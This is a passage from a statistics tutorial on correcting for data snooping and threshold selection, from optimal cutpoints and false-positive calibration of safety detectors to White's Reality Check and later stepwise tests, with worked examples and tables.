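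Some results remain significant after the correction. Holländer and colleagues cite a breast-cancer study by Linderholm and colleagues (2000) that reported a smallest p-value of 0.0004 for a protein that promotes blood vessel growth. If that search also covered the middle 80% of patients, the formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.012.

The method is still in use, and a recent paper on brain tumours shows how it can create a finding. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) searched for the best cutpoint in the activity of one gene in three groups of patients:

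| Patient group | Position of the best cutpoint | Apparent effect of high activity | Naive p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGGA-693 | About the median | Harmful | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| CGGA-325 | 67th percentile | Harmful | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| TCGA | 25th percentile | Protective | 0.08 | 0.70 |

An analysis that treated the gene's activity as a continuous measurement, with no cutpoint, found no association. An analyst can likewise test whether a detector's score is related to harmfulness by comparing the full distributions of scores before choosing a threshold.

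In the 1998 letter *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, Altman argued that researchers should be strongly discouraged from using the minimum p-value method, and that anyone who uses it must correct the p-value. Besides using the formula, an analyst can repeat the cutpoint search in every shuffle of a permutation test, as with kernel bandwidths. A third option is cross-validation, which classifies each patient using a cutpoint chosen from other patients' data. In *A Simulation Study of Cross Validation* (1996), Faraggi and Simon found that both cross-validation and an adjusted p-value gave approximately the correct Type I error rate.

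A correction for the choice of cutpoint does not account for the number of measurements tried. Studies of medical scans often compute dozens of texture measurements and look for the best cutpoint in each. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, a review of this literature, therefore corrected the published results first for the choice of cutpoint and then for the number of measurements.

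### Reporting a false-positive rate at a threshold chosen to meet it

Researchers often compare safety detectors by the share of harmful items they catch at a given false-positive rate. For example, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) reports this share at a 5% false-positive rate for detectors on six language models. This requires a threshold that produces the given rate, and the most readily available harmless items for setting it are those in the evaluation data.

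Suppose the engineers have 1,000 harmless prompts and want a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They sort the scores and lower the threshold as far as they can while flagging no more than ten prompts. The filter flags only scores above the threshold, so the threshold ends up at the 11th-largest score. The observed false-positive rate is exactly 1%, however good or bad the filter is. The true rate, over all the harmless prompts that the filter will ever see, follows from a short argument:

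1. For each prompt in the sample, let U be the share of all harmless prompts that score higher. This is the false-positive rate that the filter would have with the threshold at that prompt's score.
2. If the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One harmless prompt in a hundred, for instance, belongs to the top 1% of harmless prompts.
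3. The r-th largest of n scores has the r-th smallest U. With the threshold there, the true false-positive rate is the r-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. This follows the distribution known as Beta(r, n − r + 1), whose average is r/(n + 1).
4. The r-th smallest U is above p whenever fewer than r of the n prompts belong to the top share p.

The number of prompts in the top share p is binomial, like a count of heads from a biased coin, so

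P(true rate > p) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n.

Here r is 11, and the formula gives the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains ten or fewer prompts from the top 1%, when ten is the number to expect. That chance is 58%. The engineers who report a false-positive rate of 1% are thus more likely than not to have a filter that exceeds it. If they flag fewer prompts, the risk falls:

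| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 1,000 | Observed rate | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 58% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the engineers can flag only the top four. This safety margin raises the threshold, so the detector also misses more harmful prompts.

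When the engineers report a false-alarm rate of 1% from 1,000 harmless prompts, the true rate averages 1.1%, so the bias is small. The spread is a larger problem, because the true rate falls between 0.6% and 1.7% in 90% of cases. With 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 flagged, the true rate still exceeds 1% in 53% of cases, but seldom by more than 0.2 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1%, the engineers can then flag 83 prompts (0.83%), compared with 4 (0.4%) in the smaller sample.

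These figures hold for every detector with continuous scores, because the derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. If many prompts share a score, as when a language model rates them from 1 to 10, the formula gives an upper limit on the risk instead of the exact value.

A more general tool gives a much worse answer. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the gap between the observed and true share of scores above a threshold, for all thresholds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no gap is larger than

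√(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

The limit holds at every threshold, so the engineers could pick any threshold after looking at the data. But for 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the limit is 4.3 percentage points. An observed rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of 5.3%, and even a threshold that flags none of the 1,000 prompts could have a true rate of 4.3%. The inequality uses the same limit at every threshold, so the limit has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where chance errors are largest. Near a rate of 1%, the typical chance error is about 0.3 points. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold that flags nothing has a true rate of at most 1%, the engineers would need about 18,400 harmless prompts with this inequality, but only 299 with the exact calculation.

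### Calibration sets and Neyman–Pearson classification

The engineers choose the threshold on a *calibration set*, a set of items reserved for that purpose, and measure the false-positive rate on separate test items, so the measured rate is unbiased. An analyst might similarly split the data to choose a kernel.

Even with a calibration set, the engineers need the safety margin to keep the true rate reliably below the target. If they flag ten of 1,000 calibration prompts, the true rate still has a 58% chance of exceeding 1%. The test set can help them detect this but doesn't prevent it. The test result also varies by chance, so a measured rate anywhere between about 0.4% and 2% on 1,000 fresh harmless prompts would be unremarkable.

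*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) turned the exact calculation into a general procedure. The name "Neyman-Pearson" comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's approach to hypothesis testing, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. The paper's term for the detector's false-positive rate is "type I error".

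Their algorithm splits the harmless items in half, trains the detector on one half and all the harmful items, and scores the other half. It sets the threshold at the lowest of these scores for which the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds the target is at most δ. With 1,000 harmless items in the second half, a 1% target and δ = 5%, this is the fifth-largest score. The user can repeat the random split several times and combine the detectors by vote. In simulations, voting kept the false-positive rate under control and caught more harmful items, but the mathematical guarantee covers only a single split.

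Tong and colleagues compared the new algorithm with common practice in a simulation with a 5% target for the false-positive rate. Each of 1,000 data sets had 1,000 items, about half of them in the class that the detector should not flag. When they used the lowest threshold that met the target on the data, only about half of the detectors had a true rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. It averaged each threshold's false-positive rate over five parts of the data and chose the threshold from those averages. This was effectively the naive method, because it held out no data from the choice. With the new algorithm, at least 95% of the detectors met the target.

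The guarantee requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) harmless calibration items for a target false-positive rate α and confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this is 59 items for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With exactly the minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. The data used to train the detector do not count towards the minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that they affect how many harmful items the detector misses, but not whether it stays within its false-positive limit.

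The minimum sample size applies to the class whose errors the user wants to limit, which may be the rare one. Tong and colleagues also tried their method on a data set for predicting state-led mass killings, where they wanted to limit how often it missed one. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations were mass killings, so splitting the data left 30 for choosing the threshold. A 5% limit at 90% confidence requires 45, so they could not guarantee it. They suggested a 20% limit, which kept the other kind of error at no more than 40%.

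The algorithm, like the Beta calculation, assumes that calibration items and future items are drawn independently from the same source. Deployed systems can easily violate this assumption.

### Treating each threshold as a hypothesis

The calculation also covers only one detector. Suppose the engineers have ten filters and use the same 1,000 prompts to set a threshold for each, so that each filter flags its four highest-scoring prompts. They then keep the filter that catches the largest number of harmful prompts. Each filter has a 2.9% chance of exceeding the 1% limit, so the chance for the selected one could be as high as 29%. With a Bonferroni correction, each filter may flag only its top two.

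*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats such choices as a multiple-testing problem. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate, or *risk*, is above the limit α. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the setting. The method computes a p-value for each setting from the calibration data, then applies a procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a risk of at most α. The user can therefore pick any certified setting, even by reusing the same data, for instance to find the one that catches the most harmful prompts. The method may also certify no settings.

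A Bonferroni correction would test each of 100 thresholds at a level of 0.05%, which is stricter than necessary for neighbouring thresholds. Using exact binomial p-values, the engineers could then certify only thresholds that flag at most one of the 1,000 harmless prompts.

*Fixed sequence testing* avoids this drawback. Before looking at the calibration data, the engineers put the thresholds in order, starting with the highest, which is the most likely to meet the limit. They test each one at the full 5% level and stop at the first that fails. This needs no correction because they can't certify any bad threshold without first certifying the earliest bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. With exact binomial p-values, the engineers can certify thresholds that flag up to four of the 1,000 prompts, as many as Tong and colleagues' method allows.

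The choice of p-value matters at such low rates. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes a version of Learn then Test that can use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a p-value of exp(−2n(α − observed rate)²) when the observed rate is below α. If the filter flags none of 1,000 harmless prompts and the limit is 1%, this p-value is 0.82, while the exact binomial p-value is 0.00004. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper inequality that works for any loss between 0 and 1, not just right-or-wrong outcomes. In the filter example, it would allow three flagged prompts.

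For a single threshold and a false-positive limit, Learn then Test therefore offers little that the exact calculation does not. Unlike the exact calculation, it also works for errors that can either rise or fall as the threshold goes up, such as the share of flagged items that are harmless. It can also handle several settings or limits at once, such as a pair of thresholds that must keep both false positives and missed attacks below agreed levels. Several settings have no obvious order for fixed-sequence testing, so Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data.

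### Tuning a threshold for F1

Many detector studies choose the threshold that maximises a single score instead of one that meets a limit. The most common such score is F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and *recall*, the share of harmful items that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that catches 80 of 100 harmful items and also flags 40 harmless ones has a precision of 67%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.73. F1 does not depend on how many harmless items the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

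*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of threshold affects F1. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. The study used it to detect behavioural failures in language models, such as deception, following instructions hidden in a document, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. On 31 benchmarks, the study asked Jev a generic yes-or-no question about each item and flagged the item if the probability of "yes" reached a threshold.

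With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the median F1 was 0.706. It rose to 0.822 when Guo and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, choosing a threshold on each half of the items and applying it to the other half. Unlike the cross-validation in Tong and colleagues' simulation, this method doesn't use the items being scored to choose their threshold. When Guo and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same items they scored, the median was 0.849.

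The increase from 0.706 to 0.822 is not inflation, because it was measured on items that were not used to choose the threshold. The further increase to 0.849 shows how much a team could raise its reported score by tuning on the scored items. Part of this increase is the winner's curse. The rest arises because each cross-validated threshold was chosen on only half of the items, and is probably a little worse than one chosen on all of them. The gap of 0.027 is therefore a rough upper estimate of the inflation. Because it is a difference between two medians, it can hide larger gaps on individual benchmarks. Over a somewhat larger collection of 48 data sets, the averages were 0.761 with cross-validation and 0.811 with the threshold chosen on the scored items, a gap of 0.050.

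The benefit of tuning depended heavily on where the benchmark's labels came from. Guo and colleagues call a label validated if it follows directly from a known correct answer or if someone has checked the scoring method against human judgements. The table gives median F1 scores. Its first row includes three benchmarks with faulty labels, which are not shown as a separate group.

| Source of labels | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold fitted on 10 items | Cross-validated threshold | Flagging everything |
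|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 benchmarks | 0.706 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.568 |
| Validated (8) | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Unvalidated, language-model judge (16) | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.595 |
| Unvalidated, fixed rule (4) | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.597 |

Tuning the threshold did not help on the benchmarks with validated labels. The largest gains came from four benchmarks where Jev ranked the items well but gave most failures a probability below 0.5. Even when a detector's probabilities are perfectly accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. That threshold is about 0.42 here, not 0.5.

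A cross-validated gain in F1 can also be real without being useful. In one benchmark on agreeing with users, 82% of the items were failures. Tuning the threshold with cross-validation raised F1 from 0.640 to 0.901, the same score as flagging every item. On three other benchmarks where failures were the large majority, the tuned threshold also did no better than flagging everything.

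## White's Reality Check step by step

The corrections described so far suit data that an analyst can split, shuffle or collect again, but economists who forecast share prices have only one market history to work with. Its days come in a fixed order, researchers usually know which forecasting methods have done well in it, and fresh data can take years to arrive.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, set out to make testing possible in this situation. White defines *data snooping* as using the same data more than once to select a model or draw statistical conclusions, and illustrates it with an old newsletter scam. A swindler sends 1,024 people a free forecast for next week's market, telling half that prices will rise and the other half that they will fall. Each week the swindler drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After seven weeks, eight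 people have seen seven correct forecasts in a row, and some of them may pay for the next one.

Bonferroni corrections only put an upper limit on the p-value, and with thousands of candidates that limit is often useless. White wanted a method that estimates the p-value itself and accounts for how similar the candidates are.

### The null hypothesis

The analyst first chooses a *benchmark model* to compare the candidates with, such as the old filter or a forecast that always equals the average past return. For candidate k and observation t, let f_k,t be the candidate's performance minus the benchmark's. In the filter example, f_k,t is 1 if only the new filter is right about a prompt, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. For a forecast, it could be the reduction in squared error, and for a trading strategy, the extra return.

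Let E[f_k] be the candidate's true average advantage. The null hypothesis is

max over k of E[f_k] ≤ 0,

which means that no candidate is truly better than the benchmark model. In White's setup, the analyst estimates each forecasting model only on days before the one it predicts. No model is trained on the days that determine its score, so the inflation comes entirely from picking the best of many.

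### The algorithm

With n observations, the test has five steps:

1. Compute f_k,t for every candidate and every observation, and let m_k be candidate k's average.
2. Compute the test statistic V, the largest value of √n × m_k over all the candidates.
3. Draw n observations at random from the original ones, with replacement. Using this same draw for every candidate, compute each candidate's new average, m*_k.
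4. Compute V*, the largest value of √n × (m*_k − m_k) over all the candidates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. White suggests 500 or 1,000. The p-value is the share of the V* values that are larger than V.

The best of the ten filters won 39 disagreements and lost 21, so its average advantage is 18/500, or 0.036, and V is about 0.80. About 1% of the V* values would exceed 0.80 if this filter had been the only candidate, and roughly 10% would with ten unrelated filters. These figures are a little lower than the 1.4% and 13% from the exact coin-flip calculation because the bootstrap approximates the distribution of the maximum.

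Resampling the observed prompts treats them as the whole population, in which candidate k has a true advantage of m_k. Step 4 subtracts m_k to simulate candidates that have no advantage but are as noisy and as closely related as the real ones. Without the subtraction, most V* values would be about as large as V or larger, and the test would almost never reject.

This gives every candidate a true advantage of exactly zero, although the null hypothesis also allows candidates that are worse than the benchmark model. Kim (2020), in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability*, explains why this is safe. Making a candidate worse cannot raise the maximum, so the critical value for candidates that all equal the benchmark model is high enough for every other case. Statisticians call the case where all candidates equal the benchmark *least favourable*. The argument fails for a statistic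 that can rise when a candidate gets worse. Song's later hybrid test used such a statistic with the same case, and Kim shows that its false-alarm rate could exceed 11% at a nominal 5%.

### Why every candidate gets the same draw

Suppose two candidates are the same filter with decision thresholds of 0.80 and 0.81. Prompts that favour the first nearly always favour the second, so the two averages rise and fall together across resamples, as they would across new samples of prompts. The V* values therefore reflect the correlation between the candidates, as the shuffled statistics do in a permutation test. If each candidate were resampled separately, the candidates would look unrelated and the critical value would be higher than necessary.

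White also describes a version without resampling, which estimates all the variances and covariances and then simulates correlated normal variables. For the 3,654 candidates in White's example, this requires nearly 6.7 million estimates. The bootstrap version needs only the running maximum for each resample.

The analyst also doesn't have to refit any model to the resampled data, provided that errors in the fitted parameters have little effect on the measured advantage. They have little effect when the models are fitted to minimise the same squared error that the test measures, or when the fitting period is much longer than the test period.

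### Resampling days in blocks

Drawing prompts one at a time is correct if they are independent, because their order then carries no information. But with daily forecasts, if a model that beats the benchmark model today is likely to beat it again tomorrow, its average advantage over a year is noisier than an average over the same number of independent days. Drawing single days breaks up these runs, which makes the critical value too low. For example, if the correlation between one day's advantage and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further day, the true standard deviation of the average is about 1.7 times the ordinary bootstrap estimate. A 5% test of even a single useless candidate would then reject the null hypothesis about 17% of the time.

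White therefore uses a method that Politis and Romano (1994) introduced in *The stationary bootstrap*. It draws blocks of consecutive days:

1. Pick a day at random.
2. With probability q, pick another day at random. Otherwise, take the day that followed the last one in the real history, going back to the first day after reaching the end.
3. Repeat step 2 until the resample has n days.

The blocks have random lengths that average 1/q days. Unlike the fixed-length blocks used in earlier methods, they produce a *stationary* series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour is the same at every position.

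If q is 1, every block is a single day and the method becomes the ordinary bootstrap, which is enough for independent items. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes a forecasting application that uses the ordinary bootstrap for unordered data and chooses the average block length automatically for time series.

### An example with 3,654 forecasting models

White tried the method on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The candidates drew on 29 indicators that traders compute from past prices, such as the change over the last few days, the slope of the recent trend, and the share of recent days on which the price rose. Each candidate was a linear model with three of these indicators, and White tried all 3,654 combinations. The benchmark model used no indicators and always predicted the average past return, which is the right prediction if price changes are unpredictable.

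The first forecasts used models fitted on about three years of data. The test covered the next 758 trading days, from June 1991 to May 1994. White measured performance by squared error and by how often a model correctly predicted whether the market would rise or fall. The bootstrap used 500 resamples with an average block length of two days. The naive p-value comes from applying the same bootstrap to the best model alone.

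| | Squared error | Direction of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | Typical error of 0.637% | Right on 54.7% of days |
| Benchmark model | Typical error of 0.641% | Right on 50.8% of days |
| Naive p-value | 0.1068 | 0.0036 |
| Reality Check p-value | 0.3674 | 0.2040 |
| Bonferroni p-value | 1 | 1 |

The best model for predicting direction was right on 30 more days than the benchmark model. That would be strong evidence of forecasting ability if it were the only model tested. But when none of the 3,654 models has any real advantage, the best of them does at least this well about one time in five. White writes that anyone relying on the naive p-value, which ignores the other models tested, "would be seriously misled".

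The Bonferroni correction multiplies the naive p-value by the number of candidates. For direction this gives 13, which is capped at 1, the same value a result with no evidence behind it could get. The Reality Check gives only 0.20 because many of the models share indicators and make similar forecasts. Testing about 63 independent, equally noisy models would also raise a naive p-value of 0.0036 to 0.20. The best model led by four percentage points. It would have needed a lead of roughly five, or slightly less, to be significant with the Reality Check, and more than six with Bonferroni, by a rough calculation.

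White also plotted the p-value as the search went on. It dropped whenever a new best model appeared, then rose as further models failed to beat it. The rise was slow, and at times almost flat, because the new models were so similar to earlier ones. The order of the models was arbitrary, so only the final value counts as the result of the test.

The result for direction has a weaker theoretical basis than the result for squared error, because a prediction of "up" or "down" can flip when a fitted parameter changes slightly, and White's theorem does not cover such jumps. White relied instead on simulations, in which the method worked even better for direction than for squared error.

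When both are computed from the same resamples, the Reality Check p-value is never smaller than the naive p-value, so an analyst whose naive p-value is large can skip the Reality Check.

### Continuing another researcher's search

V and each V* are maximums, so adding a candidate doesn't require going back to the earlier candidates' results. The new V is the larger of the old V and the candidate's √n × m_k. Each new V* is the larger of its old value and the candidate's value in that resample.

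Researchers in different places, or years apart, can therefore continue a single search without revealing their models to each other. With 500 resamples, the first researcher passes on 501 numbers: V and the 500 values of V*. The second researcher must use the same data, benchmark model and resamples. They can reproduce the resamples if they know the test period, the value of q, the number of resamples, and the random number generator with its starting value.

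The records are only useful if every researcher includes failed models. A failed model leaves V unchanged but can raise some of the V* values, which can raise the p-value. A researcher who contributes only successful models makes the p-value too small.

### Conditions for a valid result

White's theorem assumes a finite candidate set that does not grow with the amount of data. White argues informally that a growing set can also be acceptable if the candidates are similar enough. The search for an optimal cutpoint, described earlier, is such a case.

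The analyst also has to include every candidate that anyone tried before choosing the best. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) objects that the number of candidates is often unknown or effectively infinite in modern machine learning. The bootstrap uses this number only indirectly, through each candidate's result on every observation, and those results are harder to recover than a count.

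The guarantee holds only for large samples. It requires the average advantages to be approximately normal and the bootstrap to reproduce their joint distribution. For time series, the data must also behave stably over time, and distant days must be nearly unrelated. As Kim points out, White shows that for any given true state of affairs the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% or below as the sample grows, but does not give a single sample size that is large enough for all of them. White reports that false-alarm rates in early simulations were usually, but not always, below the stated level, and that the approximation was better when the data had fewer extreme values.

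Gogas's simulation shows that the Reality Check can prevent false alarms but also miss real signals. On 200 artificial series where the last value is the best possible forecast, the best of ten models appeared to beat that forecast in 32% of cases, but the Reality Check never rejected the null hypothesis that no model beats it. The test also never rejected the null on 100 series with a strong real signal and a test period of only 60 observations. Gogas attributes this to the method's low power when the candidate set includes poor models.

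White notes that the method also applies directly to hold-out data, so it does not require a time series. An analyst could train neural networks of several sizes, choose the one with the best score on a hold-out set, and use the same set to test whether it really beats a simpler model. White thought a similar test would probably work for models chosen by cross-validation, but left the proof to later research.

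### A century of trading rules

The best-known early application tested trading rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares. In 1992, Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron found that 26 simple rules all did better than holding cash between 1897 and 1986, but warned that they could not rule out data snooping. Data snooping can affect even researchers who try only a few rules, because traders may have tried thousands over the years and remembered only those that happened to work.

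Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, tried to reconstruct this wider search. They collected types of rules that traders had used during the period and varied the details, which gave 7,846 rules, including the original 26. They then ran the Reality Check on the original 90 years and on later data that included S&P 500 futures, which are cheap to trade and make it easy to bet on a fall. The benchmark was staying out of the market.

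| Data | Rules in the candidate set | Best rule's yearly return | Naive p-value | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 26 | 10.1% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 7,846 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 26 | 8.6% | 0.055 | 0.154 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 7,846 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 26 | 4.3% | 0.204 | 0.421 |
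| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 7,846 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The original finding held up. The best rule over the 90 years compared the price with its five-day average, and its success was too great to be explained by a search through 7,846 rules. In the later data, no rule was significantly better than staying out of the market, although the best ones had low naive p-values. Block length made little difference. For the futures, average lengths of 100, 10 and 2 days gave Reality Check p-values of 0.926, 0.908 and 0.909.

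Sullivan and colleagues also tested the rule that had been best up to the end of 1986 on the next ten years of data, which they had not used to choose it. The rule earned 2.8% a year, with a p-value of 0.32.

A rule with a significant result may still have been unprofitable in practice. Over the century to 1996, the five-day rule earned 17.2% a year before costs, but it traded about 63 times a year, so a cost of 0.27% per trade would have cancelled the gain. That return also depended on trading at the same closing price that triggered the signal. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the best rule's return fell to 7.8%. This was still significant, but the best result was no longer significant when they measured performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by its standard deviation (Reality Check p-value 0.26).

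The result can also depend heavily on which rules the analyst includes. For 1915–1938, the p-value for the best Sharpe ratio rose from 0.05 to above 0.60 over the first 500 rules, fell below 0.01 when a better rule appeared, and ended at 0.056 after all 7,846. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that traders may have tried more rules, but argue that omitting them would make the p-value too small only if they did no better than the best included rule and behaved very differently from the included rules.

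About 300 of the rules traded so rarely that a bootstrap resample could contain none of their trades, and such a resample could not show how much their returns might vary by chance. This did not affect the main results, because the winning rules traded more often. But the same problem would arise with a filter that differs from the old one on only two or three of 500 prompts.

The Reality Check cannot show why the rules stopped working. The later decade included the crash of October 1987, but excluding that year did not change the conclusion. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the rules may once have worked, until cheaper computing, lower trading costs and more active markets removed the patterns the rules relied on.

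## Later corrections built on the Reality Check

White sets the critical value as though every candidate were as good as the benchmark model. This keeps false alarms at or below the stated rate, but it gives poor candidates too much influence. Suppose the engineers add 90 broken filters to their original ten. A broken filter has almost no chance of coming first, but the Reality Check shifts its average up to zero before measuring how high the maximum can go by luck. Each broken filter therefore raises the critical value as much as a sound one would, and a real improvement among the original ten may no longer be significant.

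### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

In 2005 the econometrician Peter Hansen proposed a version of the Reality Check that divides each candidate's average advantage by its standard error and no longer treats clearly poor candidates as equal to the benchmark model.

Dividing by the standard error matters when some candidates are noisier than others. Suppose filter A disagrees with the old filter on 60 of the 500 prompts, and filter B, built from scratch, disagrees on 240. Under the null hypothesis, the standard deviation of B's lead in wins over losses is twice that of A's. If their results are uncorrelated, the Reality Check requires either filter to lead by about 26, almost entirely because of B's noise. With Hansen's change, A needs a lead of about 15 and B about 30. If A wins 39 of its disagreements and loses 21, its lead of 18 is enough for Hansen's test but not for White's.

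To find the clearly poor candidates, let s_k be the estimated standard deviation of √n × m_k, where m_k is candidate k's average advantage over n observations. Hansen counts the candidate as clearly poor if

√n × m_k / s_k < −√(2 log log n).

White centres every candidate's resampled averages on zero. Hansen does the same except for clearly poor candidates, whose resampled averages stay centred on their own negative averages. These candidates therefore rarely produce the maximum.

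The cutoff is 1.91 standard errors below zero for 500 observations and 2.29 for a million. It moves this slowly because it is based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its true value as data accumulate. With enough data, a candidate that equals the benchmark model stays above the cutoff, while a worse candidate falls further and further below it. With 500 observations, an equal candidate still has about a 3% chance of being misclassified as worse.

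The effect on power can be large. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated candidates, 99 of which are no better than the benchmark model. The last one either equals the benchmark model or beats it by 2.5 standard errors. If both tests use standardised advantages, so that only the centring differs, a large-sample calculation for 500 observations gives these rejection rates at the 5% level:

| The other 99 candidates | No real improvement: Reality Check | No real improvement: Hansen | One real improvement: Reality Check | One real improvement: Hansen |
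|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benchmark model | 5.0% | 5.1% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 standard errors worse | 0.05% | 0.1% | 22% | 29% |
| 4 standard errors worse | 0.05% | 2.3% | 22% | 67% |
| 6 standard errors worse | 0.05% | 5.0% | 22% | 80% |

In the last row, Hansen's test does as well as if the analyst had tried only the good candidate. It helps much less with moderately poor candidates, because nearly half of those that are 2 standard errors worse score above the cutoff. In Hansen's own simulations, the new test was also more powerful than White's and less sensitive to poor candidates.

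### Finding every candidate that beats the benchmark model

White's test and Hansen's both ask whether any candidate beats the benchmark model. The engineers may want a list of all the filters that do, for instance to pick the cheapest. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, supply one with a procedure that repeats the test on a shrinking candidate set:

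1. Use the bootstrap to find the critical value for the maximum over all candidates.
2. Declare every candidate above it better than the benchmark model, and remove those candidates.
3. Find a new critical value for the maximum over the remaining candidates.
4. Repeat until no further candidate passes.

Suppose six of ten uncorrelated filters have standardised advantages above 2.57, the critical value for ten. With those six removed, the critical value for the other four is 2.23, so one of them with an advantage of 2.4 now passes too. The critical value for the remaining three is 2.12. If none of them exceeds it, the procedure stops with seven filters on the list.

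The extra steps do not add false alarms. When the procedure first accepts a useless filter, all the useless filters are still in the set, so the critical value is at least as high as it would be for the useless filters alone. The best useless filter exceeds that value at most 5% of the time.

This argument works whichever filters are useless, so the procedure has strong control of the family-wise error rate. Weak control covers only the case in which every filter is useless. White proved only weak control because it is enough for testing the Reality Check's null hypothesis, that no candidate beats the benchmark model. Romano and Wolf show that White's critical value also gives strong control in large samples, so a company can use it to claim that the top-scoring filter itself beats the benchmark.

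Their procedure improves on the Reality Check much as Holm's method improves on Bonferroni. Holm (1979) sorts the p-values of k tests and compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, whereas the bootstrap estimates the actual dependence.

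Romano and Wolf also recommend standardising. They recompute the standard errors for every resample, whereas Hansen reuses the original ones. Romano and Wolf simulated 40 candidates with 100 observations each and tested at the 10% level. The real improvements all had the same average advantage, but half of the candidates were twice as variable as the rest. The table gives the average number of real improvements found when all the series had a correlation of 0.5.

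| Real improvements among the 40 | One step, raw | Stepwise, raw | One step, standardised | Stepwise, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 17.2 | 23.2 | 25.2 | 29.3 |

Standardising helped more than stepping here, and stepping helped little unless many candidates were good. In a second set of simulations, the best candidates were also the noisiest. With 20 real improvements, the raw stepwise method found 16.3 of them and the standardised one 13.9. The noisy winners had kept the raw method's critical value high, so it dropped sharply once the method removed them. Family-wise error rates stayed close to 10% or below throughout, peaking at 11.3%.

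The stepwise test gains power by using up the permitted error rate. Romano and Wolf found that, when some candidates were useless, a one-step test detected about as many real improvements as the stepwise test once they raised its nominal level so that both tests had the same actual error rate. But an analyst cannot know how far to raise the level. Some simulations needed no change, while others needed a nominal level above 70%.

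arch's *Module Reference*, the documentation for a Python statistics library, describes the stepwise procedure as so close to Hansen's test that the software runs one through the other.

### Westfall and Young's resampling method

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published a stepwise resampling method in 1993, seven years before the Reality Check. It resamples the data so that every null hypothesis is true, for example by shuffling labels, and uses the results to adjust each p-value for the whole set of tests.

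The proof that it has strong control relies on *subset pivotality*, which means that the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Without this condition, resampling as if every null hypothesis were true gives the wrong critical value when only some are.

Tests of correlations break this condition. Suppose an analyst measures three quantities and tests whether each pair is correlated. If the first quantity is unrelated to the other two, the null hypotheses for the two pairs that include it are true. But if the second and third quantities are correlated with each other, the sample correlations in those two tests tend to rise and fall together. A resampling scheme that removes all three correlations does not reproduce this dependence.

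Romano and Wolf do not need the condition, because they resample the data as they are and subtract the observed averages afterwards. They also work directly with the test statistics, which avoids the extra round of computation that Westfall and Young's p-values would require. However, their guarantee holds only in large samples, whereas a permutation test can be exact when the labels are exchangeable.

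### The model confidence set

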